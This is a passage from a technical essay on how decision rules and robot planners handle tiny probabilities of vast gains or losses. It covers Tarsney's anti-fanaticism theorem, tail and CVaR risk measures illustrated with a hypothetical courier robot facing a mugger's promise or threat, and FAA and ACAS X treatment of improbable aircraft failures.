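In the second choice, the agent already has an almost even chance of the prize. It can either add 1 to its payoff in every outcome or raise the probability of the prize by $2\varepsilon$.

| Option | State 1 (probability $0.5-\varepsilon$) | State 2 (probability $0.5+\varepsilon$) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | $1/\varepsilon+1$ | 1 |
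| Long shot | 0 | $1/\varepsilon$ |

The long shot's expected value is exactly 1 higher than the sure gain's in both choices. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-12}$ and the threshold $t$ is $10^{-9}$. In the first choice, tail discounting removes the prize and takes the sure gain. In the second, every outcome has a probability of about one half, so the rule removes only a sliver from each end. The long shot then leads by

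$$\frac{(0.5+\varepsilon-t)/\varepsilon}{1-2t}-\left(1+\frac{(0.5-\varepsilon-t)/\varepsilon}{1-2t}\right)=\frac{2}{1-2t}-1$$

which is slightly more than 1. Tail discounting therefore favours the long shot by slightly more than expected value does.

Tarsney thinks most practical cases resemble the second choice. A voter's preferred candidate usually has a middling chance of winning, and one more vote raises it very slightly. The voter could instead watch an hour of television, which would improve their day whoever wins. A donor deciding between giving cash to poor people and funding work to prevent human extinction faces a similar choice, since extinction is neither certain without the donation nor impossible with it.

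Measuring each option against a baseline is the remedy for a robot that already has a fair chance of a vast reward, but it doesn't help in the second choice. Suppose the baseline is the prize in state 1 and nothing in state 2. The long shot then loses $1/\varepsilon$ in state 1 and gains $1/\varepsilon$ in state 2. Each change has a probability of about one half, so the rule discards neither and selects the long shot.

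Real decisions may have this structure too. Tarsney notes that if history is sensitive enough to small changes, every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one.

Tarsney describes a rule that does take the sure gain in both choices. He calls this rule quantile discounting too, but it differs from the averaging rule of that name in the previous section. The planner orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the two options rank by rank. If one option is better at nearly every rank, and the ranks where it is worse have a total probability below the threshold, the planner chooses it, however much worse it is at those ranks. In the second choice, the sure gain is better at every rank except in a band of width $2\varepsilon$ around the middle.

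### Tarsney's theorem

This rule has a serious cost, and Tarsney proves that any rule with the same resistance to small shifts in probability must share it. He calls this resistance General Positive Anti-Fanaticism. An improvement, in his sense, replaces each outcome with a better one, for instance by adding a year of happy life. The condition requires that, for some improvement and some probability $p$ above zero, the agent always chooses to improve every possible outcome rather than move a probability of $p$ or less from a worse outcome to a better one, no matter how far apart those two outcomes are.

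Tarsney shows that this requirement is incompatible with three premises:

- **No Best Outcome.** For every outcome, there is a better one.
- **Minimal Dominance.** The agent prefers getting a better outcome for certain to getting a worse one for certain.
- **Acyclicity.** If the agent prefers B to A, C to B and D to C, it does not prefer A to D. The same holds for sequences of any length.

The proof is short if $p$ is one third. It uses three equally likely states and an ordinary outcome, called level 0. Improving that outcome once gives level 1, twice gives level 2, and so on. There is no best outcome, so the levels continue indefinitely, each better than the one before. The numbers only count improvements and don't measure how much better one level is than another.

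Each row of the table starts from a baseline, which lists the level in each of the three states. The agent can either improve all three states by one level or shift a third of the probability from the worse outcome to a better one.

| Baseline | Improve every state | Shift a third of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 4 | B: 1, 5, 5 | A: 4, 4, 4 |
| 1, 1, 5 | C: 2, 2, 6 | B: 1, 5, 5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | D: 3, 3, 3 | C: 2, 2, 6 |

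General Positive Anti-Fanaticism requires the agent to choose the improvement in every row, so it prefers B to A, C to B and D to C. But A guarantees level 4 and D only level 3, so the agent also prefers A to D by Minimal Dominance. This completes a cycle and violates Acyclicity.

A realistic value of $p$ only makes the cycle longer. If $p$ is $10^{-9}$, the proof needs a billion states and about a billion trades. Tarsney counts this in the rule's favour, since nobody is likely to lead a person through so many trades. The length is less reassuring when the agent is a program that can make millions of trades a second.

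He compares the proof to an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit about helping one person a lot or many people a little. The argument involves a million people and a million choices, one for each person. Each choice is between giving that person an extra year of life and giving everyone an extra minute. Choosing the minute every time would give each person a million minutes, or almost two years, instead of one, even though choosing the year may seem right each time.

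Any rule that scores each option with a single number satisfies Acyclicity, because numerical scores cannot rank options in a cycle. If the rule also gives higher scores to better sure outcomes, the theorem implies that it must sometimes pursue a small shift. This applies to tail discounting and to a bounded utility function that never reaches its limits.

The courier with utility limits of ±1,000 avoids this objection because its utility is flat above 1,000. But this also makes it indifferent between a guaranteed 1,000 and a guaranteed 2,000, which violates Minimal Dominance. The violation seems harmless for a courier delivering parcels, but less so for a planner whose decisions affect people's lives.

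No Best Outcome is also hard to reject. Tarsney mentions two kinds of people who might reject it: those who think that only suffering matters, so that an empty world is as good as any, and those who agree with Leibniz that the actual world is the best possible one.

The theorem has a separate negative half. General Negative Anti-Fanaticism requires the agent to accept a small enough shift of probability towards any harm, however terrible, to avoid a large enough worsening of every outcome. The proof mirrors the positive one, but replaces No Best Outcome with the premise that every outcome could be worse.

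One-sided discounting, which ignores improbable gains but counts improbable harms in full, escapes the negative half because it isn't meant to resist small shifts towards vast harms. That is also why the courier gives in to the threat. The rule still faces the positive half, since the prize in Tarsney's second choice is too probable to discard and a planner that ignores only improbable gains pursues it as well.

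### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that all the alternatives have unattractive consequences, including giving up resistance to small probabilities altogether, which the theorem might suggest. In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten times as many years but with a 0.1 percent lower chance of working. She accepts, and he keeps making the same kind of offer. After 50,000 trades, her ticket is worth $10^{50{,}000}$ years and has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of working.

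Each trade looks like an improvement, but the whole series looks disastrous. An agent that accepts every trade and ranks the last ticket above the first is reckless, Beckstead and Thomas's term for positive fanaticism. A timid agent refuses some trade because no prize, however large, would make up for the slightly lower chance. The only other option is to prefer each ticket to the one before it but not the last to the first, which violates transitivity, the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

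Each way of resolving the problem corresponds to a different kind of rule a designer could use. If the planner maximizes expected reward without any limit, it makes all 50,000 trades. If utility equals the number of years up to a limit of 1,000, it stops after three trades, with a 99.7 percent chance of a thousand years. Under tail discounting with a threshold of $10^{-9}$, it becomes timid and stops only after 20,712 trades, when its chance of getting anything is about one in a billion.

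A planner that compares options rank by rank can prefer each option to the one before it and still prefer the first to the final one. In Tarsney's example with three states, such a planner would prefer another option to each of A, B, C and D, so if all four were available at once, the designer would need a further rule for choosing among them.

Beckstead and Thomas also argue against bounded utility. Suppose $10^{10}$ extra years of happy life would bring someone extremely close to the upper bound on utility. One gamble gives her $10^{10}$ extra years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another gives her $10^{80}$ extra years for heads and two hours of misery for tails. Bounded utility can favour the first gamble, because the additional years add almost no utility and the additional hour of misery still counts against the second gamble.

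Recklessness causes trouble in gambles like the St. Petersburg game. Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless agent that satisfies some modest conditions will prefer some such gamble to every prize the gamble could pay. Suppose such an agent can play a game that pays $2^n$, or one based on the same coin flips that pays twice as much. If it chooses the second game, it may later exchange its winnings for a fresh game that pays only $2^{n-1}$. It knows it would always do so, because it prefers the fresh game to any fixed sum. It therefore chooses the first game, which is better than the fresh one, and gets half of what it would have won by playing the second game and keeping the prize.

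Reckless agents may also become obsessed with infinite payoffs. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a future civilization can either build a utopia or search for a way to create infinite value, though no such way exists. A reckless civilization would probably spend nearly all its resources on the search, and would continue unless it became completely certain of failure.

### Fanaticism and moderation

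Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks rejecting it leads to worse results. In his opening example, a donor with \$2,000 can either pay for bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value theory favours the research, however small the chance.

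He agrees that this seems absurd, but he doubts that intuitions about tiny probabilities are reliable. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results are a good reason to distrust a rule that treats small probabilities as zero merely because doing so feels natural. They are weaker evidence for fanaticism, since people who misjudge a risk of 1 percent could be wrong in either direction about a probability of $10^{-20}$.

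Wilkinson defends fanaticism mainly by pointing to the problems with rejecting it. An agent that rejects it must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. It must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Its rankings must depend on remote events that it cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. And it must often rank options differently from how it knows it would rank them if it learned more.

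Moderates, who hold that no prize can compensate for a small enough probability, can reply that fanatics have comparable problems. Fanatics too violate appealing principles when they face St. Petersburg games, and they have to accept the mugger's promise. Moderates can also abandon the weakest discounting rules. For instance, problems with splitting outcomes count against outcome discounting but not against bounded utility.

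A designer who sides with Wilkinson would leave utility unbounded and continue to maximize expected reward. The planner would then resist the safe promise only if the probability it assigned to the prize fell as fast as the prize grew. A moderate designer has to choose a utility limit or a probability threshold, and none of the arguments for moderation determines its value.

### Leaving some preferences open

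Tarsney favours what he calls permissivism, the position that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite. On this view, an agent may have no preference between a sure gain and a long shot, as long as its choices don't together guarantee a loss.

He describes a policy that achieves this by treating each choice as a commitment. Suppose an agent holds option A from the proof, which guarantees level 4, and its only initial preference is for A over D. It exchanges A for B, and from then on ranks B at least as high as A. It then exchanges B for C and ranks C at least as high as B. When someone offers D, the agent refuses, because its earlier choices imply that C is at least as good as A, and it prefers A to D. It has taken the sure improvement twice and avoided the trade that would have completed the cycle.

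A planner that follows this policy has to store its past choices, and robots in a fleet would have to share theirs. Otherwise a trader could get one robot to trade A for B and use another to complete the cycle. The designer also has to decide what the planner does while its preferences remain open, since under permissivism it may either pay the mugger or refuse.

Tarsney has since defended a more constrained version. It permits bounded utility and preferences with gaps. It forbids full fanaticism, because of the St. Petersburg problem, and complete resistance to small shifts, because of the cycles. He also argues that uncertainty about the rest of the world often leaves a planner less freedom than this version allows. The argument applies to an agent that cares about the total value of the world, most of which it can't affect. If that total is uncertain enough, and very extreme totals are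 not too improbable, a long shot can be at least as likely as a sure gain to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. When it is, almost every theory of rational choice favours the long shot.

For a vast enough prize, this happens roughly when the prize's probability exceeds the sure gain divided by the spread of the background uncertainty (the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles). If the sure gain is one life and the spread is a trillion lives, the critical probability is about $10^{-12}$. The mugger's $10^{-20}$ is far below this, so the planner may still refuse him. But a planner that measured each option against a baseline and discarded any difference with a probability below $10^{-9}$ would ignore a $10^{-10}$ chance of the prize and choose an option less likely to produce a good world. The courier doesn't face this problem, because its reward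 depends only on its own deliveries.

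## Planners that judge a plan by its worst outcomes

Tail discounting removes a plan's best and worst outcomes and scores the rest. Banks and roboticists often do nearly the opposite, scoring a plan only by its worst outcomes. Two common measures for this are value at risk and conditional value at risk, and whether the courier gives in to the stranger's threat depends on which one is used.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

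Both measures apply to losses, so larger numbers are worse. The designer first chooses a worst share of cases, $\alpha$, such as 5 percent. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that the plan has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of exceeding:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)=\min\{z:\Pr(L>z)\le\alpha\}$$

This is a quantile. It marks where the worst share begins but doesn't measure how bad the losses inside it are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within the worst share. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, proved that it can be computed as a minimum. Written for a worst share $\alpha$, their formula is

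$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_{w}\Big\{w+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-w,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $w$ is a trial threshold. The term $\max(L-w,0)$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this excess over all cases, and dividing by $\alpha$ turns it into an average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Adding $w$ puts back the part of each loss below the threshold.

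Raising $w$ by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts $\Pr(L>w)/\alpha$ from the second. The total therefore falls as long as $\Pr(L>w)>\alpha$. This puts the minimum at the VaR, so one calculation gives both measures.

Suppose a route has ten equally likely losses: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 20 and 60. The average is 10.9. With a worst share of 25 percent, the VaR is 8, because the probability of losing more than 8 is 0.2 and the probability of losing more than 6 is 0.3. The worst quarter contains the 60, the 20 and half of the 8, so the CVaR is

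$$\frac{0.1\times60+0.1\times20+0.05\times8}{0.25}=33.6$$

The formula gives the same answer.

| Trial threshold $w$ | Average excess over $w$ | Average excess divided by 0.25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 25.6 | 33.6 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 36.0 |

Splitting the 8 in half keeps the CVaR stable. If the designer lowers the worst share from 20 percent to 19.9 percent, the VaR jumps from 8 to 20, while the CVaR moves only from 40 to 40.1. Rockafellar and Uryasev find such jumps distressing when a bank may stake enormous sums on the measure.

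### Losses beyond the threshold

If the worst loss on the route were a million instead of 60, the VaR would still be 8, but the CVaR would rise to about 400,000.

A chance constraint also ignores severity, as the choice between the alley and the ring road showed. Suppose two plans each fail with probability 0.001, and a failure causes a loss of 10 under the first and $10^6$ under the second. A risk budget of 0.001 permits both. The VaR at the worst 5 percent is 0 for both, but the CVaR is $0.001\times10/0.05=0.2$ for the first and $0.001\times10^6/0.05=20{,}000$ for the second.

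Majumdar and Pavone (2017) explain in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* why the two rules share this weakness. A limit on VaR is a chance constraint, because requiring the VaR to be at most zero is the same as requiring the probability of any loss to be at most $\alpha$.

In their example, a robot chooses between two sets of possible costs. The first is 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second is 1, 1.99 or $10^{10}$, with the same probabilities. At a worst share of 30 percent, the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimizes VaR picks the second, despite its 20 percent chance of a cost of $10^{10}$. A robot that minimizes CVaR picks the first, because the CVaR is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second.

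### Coherent risk measures

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes owners deposit money to cover whatever their robots may cost. The size of the deposit is the robot's measured risk. A risk measure is coherent if the deposit satisfies four conditions:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of 100 raises the deposit by 100.
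- Positive homogeneity: if every cost is three times as large, so is the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

Measures that fail these conditions can lead to odd choices. Many roboticists have used one such measure, the average cost plus the variance. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely situations, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse, but its costs vary more, so it scores 3.75 to the second's 3.44 and the robot picks the second.

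VaR is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4 percent chance of causing damage worth 1,000. With the cutoff at the worst 5 percent of outcomes, each robot's VaR is 0, so neither needs a deposit. But the chance that at least one causes damage is 7.84 percent, so the two together need a deposit of 1,000. Under CVaR, each robot needs 800 and the pair needs 1,032. If deposits were set by VaR, an owner could hide the risk by having each robot certified separately.

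Coherence has influenced finance and robotics. Majumdar and Pavone note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) gives coherence as the reason for using CVaR in a robot's motion planner.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend a narrower class, which they call distortion risk metrics. With these metrics, it is also true that combining two costs that always rise and fall together doesn't lower the measured risk, and that plans with the same costs at the same probabilities have the same risk. CVaR belongs to this class, and so do the expected cost and the worst possible cost. Every other member is a weighted average of CVaRs taken over different worst shares of the outcomes.

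The argument assumes that costs are sums of money and that outcomes are finite in number. Positive homogeneity is hard to dispute for money, since it has to hold when the agency changes currency. It also means that a coherent measure cannot level off as a plan's losses grow, which matters once someone can threaten a loss of any size.

### Planning with CVaR over many steps

Applying CVaR to the total loss of a long plan can make a robot disagree with its own later judgement. Suppose a robot will serve one of two customers, with equal probability. With the first, it has a 25 percent chance of losing 10 and otherwise gains 10. With the second, it has the same chances of losing or gaining 20. If risk is the average loss in the worst half of cases, each customer has a risk of zero, because the losses and gains in that half cancel. But before the robot knows which customer it will serve, the worst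 half of all cases contains both possible losses and only the smaller gains, so the risk is 2.5. If the designer accepts only plans with a risk of zero or less, the robot must reject this plan now even though it is certain to find it acceptable once it knows the customer.

Majumdar and Pavone favour measuring risk one step at a time and working backwards from the end. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, built planners that do this when the robot cannot observe its true state. The risk of taking action $a$ with belief $b$ is

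$$Q(b,a)=c(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(b')\big]$$

where $c(b,a)$ is the expected immediate cost, $\gamma$ is the discount for delay, $b'$ is the belief the robot will hold after its next observation, and $V(b')$ is the risk from that point on. An ordinary planner averages $V(b')$ over all the possible next beliefs. This one simulates some of them and averages only the worst share.

Pariente and Indelman changed two existing tree-search planners, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, in this way and compared them with the originals on two simulated tasks. LaserTag is a pursuit on a grid with noisy range sensors, and LightDark is a version of the navigation task on which Moss and colleagues tested ConstrainedZero. Each planner had four seconds to plan each step and ran 200 times on each task, with the worst share set to 10 percent. The scores are the iterated CVaR of the cost, so lower is better.

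| Planner | LaserTag: original | LaserTag: with CVaR | LightDark: original | LightDark: with CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 15.06 | 12.47 | 25.73 | 16.72 |
| PFT-DPW | 26.04 | 16.33 | 37.68 | 18.52 |

The reductions of 17 to 51 percent show that the planners improve the measure they optimize, which is a modest test. The researchers estimated that measure from only five simulated beliefs at each step, so the "worst 10 percent" was in practice the worst of five.

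In a later comparison, Pariente and Indelman's other planner, which keeps the expected return as its objective and applies CVaR to each step's cost, was tested on a version of LaserTag with danger zones. A step inside a zone earned 10 with probability 0.9 and lost 90 with probability 0.1, so its expected value was zero. Over 500 runs, ordinary POMCPOW averaged 4.03 steps per run in the zones. The version that applies CVaR to each step's cost averaged 0.04, and the iterated version averaged 0.02.

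Caution had a larger drawback in a task where the robot had to push an object past an obstacle. Applying CVaR to each step's cost reduced POMCPOW's collisions from 2.79 to 1.66 per run, but it also reduced the share of runs in which the robot reached its goal from 64 to 33 percent. With the iterated version, the robot had 2.18 collisions per run and reached its goal in 71 percent of runs, so guarding against bad outcomes doesn't always make a planner achieve less.

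### The courier under tail measures

Suppose the courier ranks its options by the average reward in the worst 5 percent of cases. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), a study of four-legged robots, writes the formula for rewards $R$ instead of losses:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\sup_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\eta-\frac{\max(\eta-R,\,0)}{\alpha}\Big]$$

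A delivery earns 10 in every case, so its worst 5 percent of cases average 10. If the robot accepts the promise, it earns nothing except in the $10^{-20}$ of cases where the prize arrives. Those are its best cases, so the worst 5 percent average 0 however large the prize is, and the robot refuses.

For the threat, the best value of $\eta$ is 10. Refusing then leads to a shortfall of $10^{30}$ with probability $10^{-20}$, and its value is

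$$10-\frac{10^{-20}\times10^{30}}{0.05}=10-2\times10^{11}$$

Giving in is worth 0, so the robot hands over the parcel. The threatened loss counts 20 times as much as it would in an ordinary expected value, because all of it falls within the worst twentieth of cases.

The stranger can therefore get a parcel with a smaller threat. An expected-reward maximizer gives in once the threatened loss exceeds $10^{21}$, but this robot gives in at $5\times10^{19}$. If a more cautious designer has the robot consider only the worst 0.1 percent of cases, an even smaller threat works, because the loss then counts for 1,000 times its weight in the expected reward.

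Iterating CVaR can increase the weight much more. Suppose the threat comes true only if five events happen in sequence, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the robot observes each one as it happens. The overall probability is still $10^{-20}$. But with CVaR set to the worst 5 percent, each stage multiplies the weight of the loss by 20. Without discounting for delay, the loss therefore counts for $20^5$, or 3.2 million, times its expected weight. A mugger could gain by telling a longer story even if the extra detail made it no more believable.

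A planner that ranks options by the 5 percent quantile of reward rejects both proposals. That quantile is 10 for delivering the parcel, whether or not the stranger has made his threat, and 0 for handing it over. The robot keeps its parcel because a quantile does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. For the same reason, VaR ranks a one-in-five chance of losing ten billion as the better option in Majumdar and Pavone's example.

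The other measures they recommend don't protect the courier from threats either. Each is a weighted average of CVaRs, and every CVaR weights a rare loss at least as heavily as expected value does. Some also fail to protect it from the promise. If a designer puts 99 percent of the weight on the worst 5 percent of cases and 1 percent on the ordinary average, accepting the promise is worth $10^8$, so the robot pays.

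Published planners avoid the problem with threats by limiting the size of losses. Both papers by Pariente and Indelman assume costs within fixed limits, and their bounds on estimation error grow in proportion to the range of costs. *RCSP* (2026), a navigation planner that uses CVaR, also assumes bounded reward and bounded risk. If the courier could lose at most 1,000, the threat would subtract only $2\times10^{-16}$ from the value of refusing, and the robot would deliver its parcel. Without such a limit, a planner that uses CVaR resists the promise but gives the threat more than its expected weight. One-sided discounting leads to the same two choices, although it leaves the threat at its expected weight.

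The asymmetry also appears when expected values are infinite. The St. Petersburg game pays 2 dollars half the time, so the average payoff in the worst 5 percent of outcomes is 2 dollars, no matter how fast the larger prizes grow. If the player instead has to pay those prizes, the average loss in the worst 5 percent is infinite. CVaR can therefore rank options with unbounded gains, but it may fail when losses are unbounded.

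### Ordinary gains outside the worst share

CVaR discards probable gains as well as improbable ones. Suppose a customer offers the courier robot a 90 percent chance of earning 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of earning nothing. The worst 5 percent of outcomes average 0, so the robot would choose a guaranteed 10 instead. Tail discounting with a threshold of $10^{-9}$ would value the same offer at about 900.

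The same feature can stop an agent from learning. Training methods for CVaR typically adjust the policy using only the worst runs. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the result "blindness to success". If an agent earns nothing in 90 percent of its runs and succeeds in the rest, the worst 5 percent of runs all earn nothing, and training never uses the successes. The paper proves that the chance of escaping this deadlock falls exponentially as the share of identical poor runs grows beyond the share used for training. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps all the runs in training but caps the high returns, so the agent can learn from its successes without pursuing extremely high returns. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still states that blindness to success can slow learning significantly.

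### CVaR as a constraint

A designer who doesn't want to give up ordinary gains can maximize expected reward and use CVaR only to limit losses. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) sets this problem for a tree-search planner:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\le\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the highest acceptable average loss in the worst share. The paper proves that if the planner has visited each point in its search tree often enough and its estimate meets the limit, the true CVaR is very likely to meet it too, within a small margin.

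For the courier, suppose a crash is a loss of 1,000, the worst share is 5 percent and $\tau$ is 10. An ordinary delivery has a crash probability of 0.0004, so its CVaR is $0.0004\times1{,}000/0.05=8$, which the constraint permits. Accepting the safe promise has the same CVaR, so the planner compares expected rewards, which are $10^{10}$ for accepting and 10 for delivering, and hands over the parcel. The constraint doesn't reduce the value of the promise, which was worthless when CVaR was the objective.

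If the robot has to cross the motorway to collect the prize, collecting it carries a crash probability of 0.01 and a CVaR of 200. A planner that doesn't randomize then won't collect the prize, however large it is, just as it wouldn't under a chance constraint.

If the designer counts the threatened harm only in the constraint, a chance constraint lets the robot refuse, but a CVaR constraint can forbid refusing because it also takes account of the size of the harm. Ordinary crashes leave the CVaR 2 below its limit, and any threatened loss above $10^{19}$ would add more than 2, so the robot hands over its parcel.

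| How the planner uses the worst 5 percent | Safe promise | Promise across the motorway | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes their average reward | Refuses | Refuses | Gives in |
| Maximizes the 5 percent quantile | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Maximizes expected reward with a limit on CVaR | Accepts | Refuses | Gives in |

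## How engineered systems treat improbable harms and improbable gains

Regulators and operators already decide which very small risks to accept in aircraft and satellites, and they publish the probabilities they use. Improbable gains rarely come up in this work. When a planner in use ignores a $10^{-20}$ chance of a vast reward, it is usually because its rewards have a maximum or because it simulates too few futures to include one with that reward.

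### Catastrophic failures in airliners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to complying with the rule, interprets this as an average probability of about $10^{-9}$ or less per flight hour. The average is the number of times the failure is expected to happen over the life of all aircraft of that type, divided by the total hours they fly. The guide allows higher probabilities for less severe failures.

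| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About $10^{-9}$ |

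The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same terms. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA's guidance for large aircraft has the same inverse relation between probability and severity, and EASA also applies the $10^{-9}$ limit to catastrophic failures in one category of vertical take-off aircraft.

Each class above minor has a probability limit 100 times lower than the class below it. If each class were also about 100 times as bad as the one below, the limits would allow roughly the same expected harm in every class. But catastrophic is the highest class, so a failure that kills two people has the same limit as one that kills 400.

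Each limit works like a separate chance constraint. It depends only on the effects of the failure, so a manufacturer can't earn a higher limit by making the aircraft cheaper or faster. The standard permits risks below the limit. If a type of aircraft flies 100 million hours in total, a catastrophic failure with a probability of $10^{-9}$ per hour has about a 10 percent chance of happening at least once.

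A separate rule on single failures requires designers to assume that any one component can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and to ensure that the failure would not be catastrophic. If the loss of one bolt would bring down the aircraft, a calculated failure rate of $10^{-12}$ per hour is not enough to make the design acceptable. The FAA makes narrow exceptions, such as for failures so physically implausible that nobody expects them ever to happen.

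Under the rule for single failures, the designer treats a tiny probability as if it were 1, which is the opposite of probability discounting. The rule also covers groups of failures that the designer can't show to be independent. Suppose two hydraulic systems each have a $10^{-5}$ chance of failing per hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is $10^{-10}$, which is below the limit. But if a single leak could disable both, and the chance of such a leak is $10^{-6}$, the true risk is about 10,000 times higher.

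Estimates of small probabilities often depend on assumptions, which helps explain why the FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable. Even a figure below $10^{-9}$ is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can occur. FAA guidance also says that analysts can't yet assign useful probabilities to mistakes by crews and mechanics.

Emergency evacuations involve so many factors that the FAA considers their probability impossible to determine. It therefore exempts evacuation equipment from the probability limits and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. This response to poor evidence differs from the one in Rethink Priorities' argument for rounding down.

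Older guidance came closer to discounting improbable harms. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) told designers to assume that further failures would follow the first on the same flight, unless the probability of the combination was extremely low. A designer could therefore leave out a combination by showing that it was improbable enough. The current guide says designers should consider further failures and their combinations, but still accepts catastrophic combinations whose probability is below the limit.

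Some failures stay hidden until a second one makes them dangerous. Designers divide the allowed risk between the two failures, much as the p-Sulu Planner divides a risk budget among steps. If the limit is $10^{-9}$ per hour and the chance that the hidden failure is present is 1 in 1,000, the second failure may have a probability of about $10^{-6}$ per hour. If the second failure has a probability of $10^{-5}$ per hour, the chance that the hidden one is present must be no more than 1 in 10,000.

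### The origin of the one-in-a-billion limit

The limit comes from the certification of the supersonic airliner Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that such faults should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours, a probability of $10^{-7}$ per hour.

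Checking that the combined probability of every possible catastrophe stayed below $10^{-7}$ proved impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally:

$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}$$

By Boole's inequality, if an aircraft really has at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and each meets its limit, the total probability is at most $10^{-7}$, even if the failures are correlated. An aircraft with 300 such failures, all exactly at the limit, could have three times the intended risk.

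The calculation starts from the accident rate of the time and doesn't account for how bad a crash is or what air travel is worth. Buffon similarly based his threshold of 1 in 10,000 on a daily risk of death that people already ignored. The FAA stresses that its figures aren't goals for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed using both the figures and the rule on single failures have had an acceptable safety record.

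This may be the best argument for the threshold, but it wouldn't carry over to a planner facing the stranger. Aviation has decades of evidence about whether its limit works, and its calculation leaves out threats because the guide's definition of an external event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts.

### ACAS X

ACAS X is a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems that can advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The designers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and smaller penalties to events such as alerting the pilot or reversing earlier advice. They calculate in advance which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, without capping the probability of a collision, and the system on board looks up the result.

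Suppose an aircraft collision-avoidance system assigns a penalty of 1 to a near collision and 0.01 to an alert. If an alert would reduce the probability of a near collision from 0.03 to 0.005, it reduces the expected penalty by 0.025, which is more than the alert's own penalty, so the system gives the alert. If it would reduce the probability from 0.003 to zero, the reduction is only 0.003, so the system waits and checks again as the aircraft get closer.

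ACAS X has no threshold below which it treats a risk as zero. It weights a probability of 0.003 as exactly 0.003, and it waits only when the penalty for alerting outweighs the risk. Waiting has a benefit because pilots who receive many unnecessary warnings may stop trusting them.

Moss and colleagues tested their chance-constrained planner on a simulated task modelled on ACAS X, but the system on real aircraft uses costs rather than a chance constraint. They also note that industries such as aviation often specify a target failure probability. Designers can meet such a target using costs by adjusting them until the failure rate in simulated encounters is low enough. However, they have to find suitable costs by trial, a disadvantage of penalties that Ono and colleagues point out.

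The system assigns the same cost to every near collision, whether it involves two small aircraft or two full airliners, and whether or not they touch. That cost is also finite, which limits the weight the system can give a threat. In the example, a $10^{-20}$ chance of a near collision adds only $10^{-20}$ to the expected cost, much less than the 0.01 for an alert. If the designers had set the cost of a near collision at $10^{30}$, the same chance would add $10^{10}$, and the system would send an alert whenever doing so removed that risk.

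ACAS X's calculation includes no vast gains, because the best possible outcome is to avoid a near collision without disturbing the pilots unnecessarily.

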